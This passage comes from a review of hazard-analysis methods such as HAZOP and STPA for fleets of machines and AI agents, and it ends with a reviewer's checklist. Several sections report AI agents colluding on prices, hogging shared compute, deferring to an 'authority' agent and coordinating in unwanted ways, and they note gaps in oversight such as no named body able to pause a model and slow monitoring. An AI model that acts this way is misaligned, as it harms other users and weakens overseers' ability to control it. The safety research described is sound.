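| Open | No central authority; agents meet on public infrastructure | Driverless cars from many owners on a public road |

For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act on it, much as a HAZOP worksheet names the person responsible for each action. This is the most useful thing they take from classical hazard analysis, because in the second and third tiers a company may find a hazard that it cannot remove alone. They present a selection of risks weighted by current evidence instead of adopting its systematic search, so a team that only works through their list has no procedure for finding other risks. Applying guide words to the messages between agents would be a sensible addition.

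They also concentrate on interactions between agents rather than between agents and people. The San Francisco power cut shows that people can be the bottleneck even in the first tier, and Reid and colleagues do mention saturated human oversight as one of their concerns.

### STPA for frontier AI

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply STPA, which starts from unsafe commands, to the most capable AI models. They treat loss of control as a system leaving the limits set by its safety constraints. They go through a control loop, including the controller's process model, the sensors and the delays, and give prompts for ways AI could make each part fail. Their example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts should help an analyst who knows STPA but not AI. However, they are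 based on a simple loop with one controller, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents largely to future work.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They define loss of control more narrowly, as the inability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They used STPA together with FRAM, a method for finding normal variations that combine, and STECA, a relative of STPA for systems that are still early concepts.

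In STECA, the analyst reads a description of how an organisation is supposed to work and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies this way. Four control actions had no named person or body assigned to them, including the authority to pause or restrict a model. The documents named a controller that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. These gaps are in the public record, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled them internally. They also expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents.

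They set HAZOP aside because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear design intent, and FMEA because it lists failures of individual components. The point about FMEA is fair, but they dismiss HAZOP too quickly. One of their own findings concerns a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long compared with how fast an agent can act. An agent that makes one change a minute would make 30 before anyone could respond. A team that applied the HAZOP guide word LATE to the monitoring report would find the same problem, if someone had first specified how soon the report should arrive.

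### Experiments on groups of agents

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 risks in simulated groups of agents. Each simulation had fixed rules and a measure of failure defined in advance. The researchers repeated every condition. Between conditions, they changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could communicate with whom, and kept the agents' roles and instructions the same. This is a good design for studying emergent behaviour because a difference between two conditions cannot come from a change in the agents.

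In one experiment, agents shared a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move up the queue. Some agents repeatedly took the cheap time, which left others with unfinished jobs. In another, sellers drifted towards high prices without any explicit way to coordinate. Warning agents against collusion or unfairness was often not enough when nothing in the environment enforced the warnings.

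When groups had to reach a decision, the majority's view tended to win, even if the moderating agent had initially opposed it. Groups with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous, which tests using only clear or very vague instructions would miss. Agents followed clear instructions and adapted to very vague ones, but with moderately ambiguous instructions, their adaptations clashed with their assigned roles.

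Huang and colleagues built each setting around a particular risk, so the results show that such failures can arise, but not how often they would in service. Some of the 15 are also not emergent in the sense that they require a group. For example, testing an agent alone could reveal that it keeps following outdated instructions.

Deference to authority is a clearer case. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, later agents consistently dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's position. A test of a single agent with no leader to defer to would not reveal this. An operator who changes which agents can communicate, or puts one of them in charge, should therefore repeat the hazard analysis, even if the agents have not changed.

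In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that unwanted coordination among OpenAI agents also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it.

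## Judging whether an analysis is good enough

A reviewer can check every entry in a 40-entry hazard log but cannot tell from the log which hazards the team missed. The reviewer therefore also has to judge what the team examined, which methods it used, and how it would learn of a hazard it had overlooked.

### Why nobody can prove completeness

A reviewer can't count the missing hazards without a complete list to compare with the log, and nobody has one. The IEC acknowledged in the first edition of its HAZOP standard that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard, and advised against relying on HAZOP alone for a complex system.

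A search can cover everything in a model and still miss hazards the model leaves out, such as the elbow on the start button in Huck's gearbox workplace. A claim of completeness therefore has to say which list it covers. A reviewer can check "we considered four kinds of unsafe command for each of these 12 commands" but can't check "we found all the hazards".

Siddique (2026) notes in *The Competence Shadow* that the severity of a failure depends on where it happens. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Experienced engineers also disagree for good reasons, and Siddique expects five of them to draw five different fault trees for the same system. A reviewer therefore can't judge an analysis against a single correct answer.

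### Coverage and traceability

Coverage is the easiest thing to check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that uses language models and has a built-in coverage check. The tool creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe command for every command, so twelve commands give 48 slots. The model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, a language model also produces the list of controllers and commands, and a controller missing from that list gets no slots.

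For a group of machines, the reviewer should also ask for a list of what the machines share. At a quarry, this might be the ramp, the charging lane, the crusher and the radio channel. Applying the guide words MORE, LESS, SAME and NO to these four items gives a table of 16 cells, and each cell needs either a deviation or a reason for leaving it empty. This table is much smaller than the one for pairs of machines, which has 4,050 cells, and the hazard of the queuing haulers would appear in it.

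A reviewer can check traceability by sampling. They pick one limit for the group, such as "the queue for charging never reaches the haul road", and follow it to a deviation, a cause, a control and a test result. Then they pick a different test result and work back. This check would quickly have found two flaws that had no safety constraint in Downes and Chung's unfinished table for the two aircraft.

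Probabilities in the log need a separate check, because they often depend on safeguards failing independently. Chambers, of the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives an example in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (2025). A driverless factory vehicle's navigation gets worse as conditions drift away from those in its training. Chambers assumes that this causes a dangerous error once in ten years, and that four safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. The expected rate of collisions is then

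0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year,

which is ten times better than the target of 10⁻⁵. But Chambers points out that the first safeguard, a program that detects anomalies, may fail together with the navigation if both learned from similar data. If it always does, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ and the margin is gone. If the remote operator, who is the second safeguard, also reacts too late, the rate is 10⁻⁴, ten times worse than the target. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence of independence for each factor.

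### What two lists reveal about a third

Comparing the results of two teams working separately, or of two methods, on the same system gives the reviewer a rough idea of how much both have missed. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares a new FMEA of a car's forward collision avoidance system with an earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Together they found 30 different hazards, so FMEA missed nine that STPA found, and STPA missed eight that FMEA found.

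Sulaman and colleagues report that STPA and FMEA shared 13 hazards. Two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 STPA hazards. STPA therefore found 11 hazards that FMEA missed, rather than the nine they report. A reviewer comparing two lists should first check that both describe hazards at the same level of detail.

Ecologists use the overlap between two catches to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and the same formula works for hazards:

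total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of hazards that each method found, and *m* is the number that both found. FMEA found 11 of the 22 STPA hazards, or half. If it finds half of all hazards, then its own 19 (21 before merging the two pairs) imply a total of 38. The two methods together found 30, so about eight are still missing. With the published counts, the estimated total is 22 × 21 / 13, or about 36, which leaves about six missing.

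The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Methods that look in different places overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Hazards that neither method can reveal make it too low, because they never enter the calculation. Both analyses covered a single car, so the estimate doesn't cover hazards that arise only when many cars interact. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to how little the system involves people, although it does warn a driver and wait for a response. Analysts have good reason to keep looking when the estimate is high, but they can't conclude from a low estimate that the analysis is complete.

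The lists need to be matched carefully. When Tetteh and colleagues compared analyses by their identifiers, two models appeared to have nothing in common because they used different names for the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better but still gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning. A reviewer should ask to see the matches as well as the percentage.

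Hazards discovered in service provide a later check on the analysis. If a team listed 36 hazards before launch and the operator discovers four more in the first year, the analysis missed at least 10% of the hazards. The operator should separately count hazards that were in the log but whose control failed, because these point to a weak control rather than an incomplete search. A year without new hazards is stronger evidence if the system ran for many hours in varied conditions, and the same is true of simulated days without a jam.

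### What comparisons of methods have tested

Kaloudi and Li rated four methods for analysing a drone swarm. STPA-SafeSec is a version of STPA that includes security, and FMVEA is a version of FMEA that also covers attacks. The other two are a Bayesian network and a "unified framework" that combines event and fault trees with an analysis of uncertainty. Kaloudi and Li took seven of the twelve factors that the International Risk Governance Council associates with emerging risks, and left out the five that concern society rather than the machines.

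| Factor | STPA-SafeSec | FMVEA | Bayesian network | Unified framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific unknowns | No | No | Thorough | Thorough |
| Loss of safety margins | Thorough | No | No | No |
| Positive feedback | Thorough | No | No | No |
| Changes over time | Thorough | No | No | No |
| Communication | Partial | Partial | Partial | Thorough |
| Unequal information | No | No | Partial | Partial |
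| Malicious acts | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

No method covers everything, and Kaloudi and Li suggest combining them. By their ratings, the best pair would be STPA-SafeSec and the unified framework, which together cover five factors thoroughly. Positive feedback is the most important factor for hazards like the one on the Millennium Bridge, and only STPA-SafeSec covers it well.

Two researchers made these ratings by judgement, based on their reading of the literature. They left the four analyses and any count of hazards for future work. In their example, an attacker feeds false data to the drones' sensors, which leads to wrong position estimates and then wrong commands. The hazard disappears without the false data, so the example does not test whether a method can find a hazard that needs no fault or attack.

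Sun and Li (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared all four methods for a car's automatic emergency brake. They used a theory of technology acceptance, which deals with why people adopt a tool. This helps a company choose a method its engineers will use, but a method can be popular and still miss hazards. The system was again part of a single car.

None of these studies tests whether a method finds hazards that arise between machines that all work as designed. Researchers could compare methods on this using a simulated fleet, much as Huck compared search programs by planting flaws in simulated workplaces. Several teams would apply each method to the same description of the fleet, without seeing the simulation, and the researchers would count how many of the known jams each team predicted. With only one team per method, a difference in results could come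 from the people rather than the method.

### Language models as analysts

A language model can fill in a HAZOP worksheet in minutes, and the result often looks like an expert's. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models the same diagram of pipes and instruments and compared the results with an expert's worksheet. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At those rates, 7 to 13 of them would be valid. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. For a reviewer, the main lesson is that resemblance to a good worksheet is poor evidence of a good analysis. The percentages are probably out of date, because the models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, and current models are far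 more capable.

*AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, used more elaborate prompts, with several steps and worked examples, to analyse a portable water plant. Experts on the system reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. This is a better test than similarity to a reference, because an expert can recognise a valid hazard that the reference lacks.

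The benchmark *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the next stage, in which engineers describe and rate a hazardous event. It tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,000 cases collected from car industry projects. The models were very good at naming who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for explaining how the malfunction would lead to the event. For assigning the safety level that ISO 26262 requires, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally.

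Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some errors more common. Across all nine models, the share of cases that needed a safety level but received none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. A reviewer should therefore not treat a written explanation as a sign that the rating is right.

These three studies do not cover emergent hazards. Two concern a single plant, and in every SAFARI case the question gives the model the malfunction, which is always unintended drive force in one vehicle. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025), in which ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM on their own. Neither model analysed the system as a whole or built on its earlier answers. This is a serious weakness when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

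A direct test would be easy to run. A researcher could give a model the floor plan and rules for the thirty hospital robots, ask for hazards, and check the answers against a simulation. The layout would have to be new, because a model may otherwise reproduce published accidents from its training data.

### How a draft can narrow the search

Siddique worries less about errors in a model's draft than about what people stop looking for after reading it. Reviewers adopt the draft's categories, spend their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard the model did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the analysis. For example, if a draft for a robot fleet lists only sensor and motor faults, reviewers may check these carefully but never consider hazards that could arise when every robot is working correctly.

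Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose that an engineer alone would find 85% of hazards and a model 65%. Reading the draft first leaves the engineer with 80% of the possible hazards in view, 30% of the effort for new ones, and a 70% chance of keeping a finding that the model lacks. The schedule shrinks to 60%. The engineer then finds only 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%, of what the model missed, and the total is

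0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer would have done better alone. Siddique estimates 90% if the engineer finishes a list first and then asks the model to find gaps.

Siddique chose these inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, so 68% and 90% are not forecasts. The formula also assumes that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, although people usually find more in the first hour of a search than in the last. In another calculation, three engineers and a model, all working separately, reach only 88%, less than one engineer who consults a model afterwards. This odd result arises because Siddique allows for blind spots shared among the three engineers and the model, but not for those shared by the single engineer and the model.

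The general argument is still plausible. Siddique cites a field experiment in which AI help lowered consultants' performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Writing the team's own list first takes little effort and gives a reviewer evidence to compare with the final log. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, also advises against simply asking a model to list hazards, because the output is hard to trace and review. It recommends an engineer-led process with fixed checkpoints.

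### What the standards require

IEC (2016) gives the current edition of its HAZOP standard a stability date of 2028. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) lists what changed. Several changes help with groups of machines:

- Teams have to follow causes and consequences across the system, and may need a more rigorous analysis where its parts are highly interlinked.
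- After finishing a part, the team considers matters such as access and the work environment, which can include looking at the system as a whole.
- When something changes, the team considers the effects on the whole system and not just on the changed part.
- The team leader and a manager sign off the final report, which includes the guide words and the marked-up drawings.

IEC also removed the section on audits and the recommended team size. Primatech, a process safety company, argues that companies should audit their studies anyway. The standard still divides a design into parts, so a team can follow it closely without writing an intent for the group.

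ISO 21448 (2022) comes closer to the problem because it deals with harm from a road vehicle that has no fault. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe its aim as showing that normal behaviour is safe. But an argument about one vehicle's normal behaviour does not cover what hundreds of such vehicles do together, as in the San Francisco power cut. VDA (2025), the German car industry association, treats HAZOP, ISO 21448 and STPA as separate methods in its guide to risk analysis, so using one does not cover the others.

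UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. McDermid and colleagues say that both UL 4600 and ISO 21448 set goals and name methods only in broad terms. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the company set a goal for its fleet as well as for each vehicle.

The main robot standards are ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues searched for swarm requirements and found none, but ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, after their search, so a reviewer should repeat it in the edition that applies to the project.

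### The argument in the safety case

Finally, the reviewer has to judge the safety case itself. McDermid and colleagues set out SACE, an eight-part process for autonomous systems. It starts with the operating context and hazardous scenarios, continues through safety requirements, design and failures, and ends with verification. It also covers how the machine behaves outside the conditions its designers planned for. For each part, SACE provides an argument pattern that the team fills in with its own evidence.

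One of these patterns contains the claim that the team has identified the relevant operating scenarios "completely and correctly". No evidence can show that a list of scenarios is complete for an open environment. A more defensible claim would state which methods the team used, which group sizes and conditions it examined, and how the operator will detect anything else. SACE also deals with one autonomous system at a time, so a team with a fleet has to define the fleet as the system or use a process for swarms, such as AERoS.

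Siddique adds that two hazard tables can look identical even when one came from careful work and the other from lightly editing a model's draft. The safety case should therefore record who or what proposed each hazard, and in what order.

### A checklist for the reviewer

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign that the team skipped it |
|---|---|---|
| What should the group do? | A measurable limit for the group, with the range of group sizes | Every requirement is about a single machine |
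| Did the team examine what the machines share? | Guide words applied to each shared road, charger, channel and operator | Every row names a component or a message |
| Can the hazard occur without a fault? | Simulations with no injected faults | The "cause" column lists only failures |
| Can a reader trace each control? | Links from the group's limit to the cause, control and test | Empty fields, or actions that nobody owns |
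| Are the probabilities independent? | A reason for each safeguard, including shared software and data | The team multiplied the figures without comment |
| Did a second team or method look? | Both original lists and the matches between them | Only a merged list exists |
| What did a language model contribute? | The team's own list, dated before the model's | The team's changes affect only the wording |
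| What does the safety case claim? | A claim that names methods, conditions and group sizes | A claim to have found every hazard |
| How will the operator notice a missed hazard? | Limits for the whole group that trigger a new analysis | No new log entries since launch, despite more machines |
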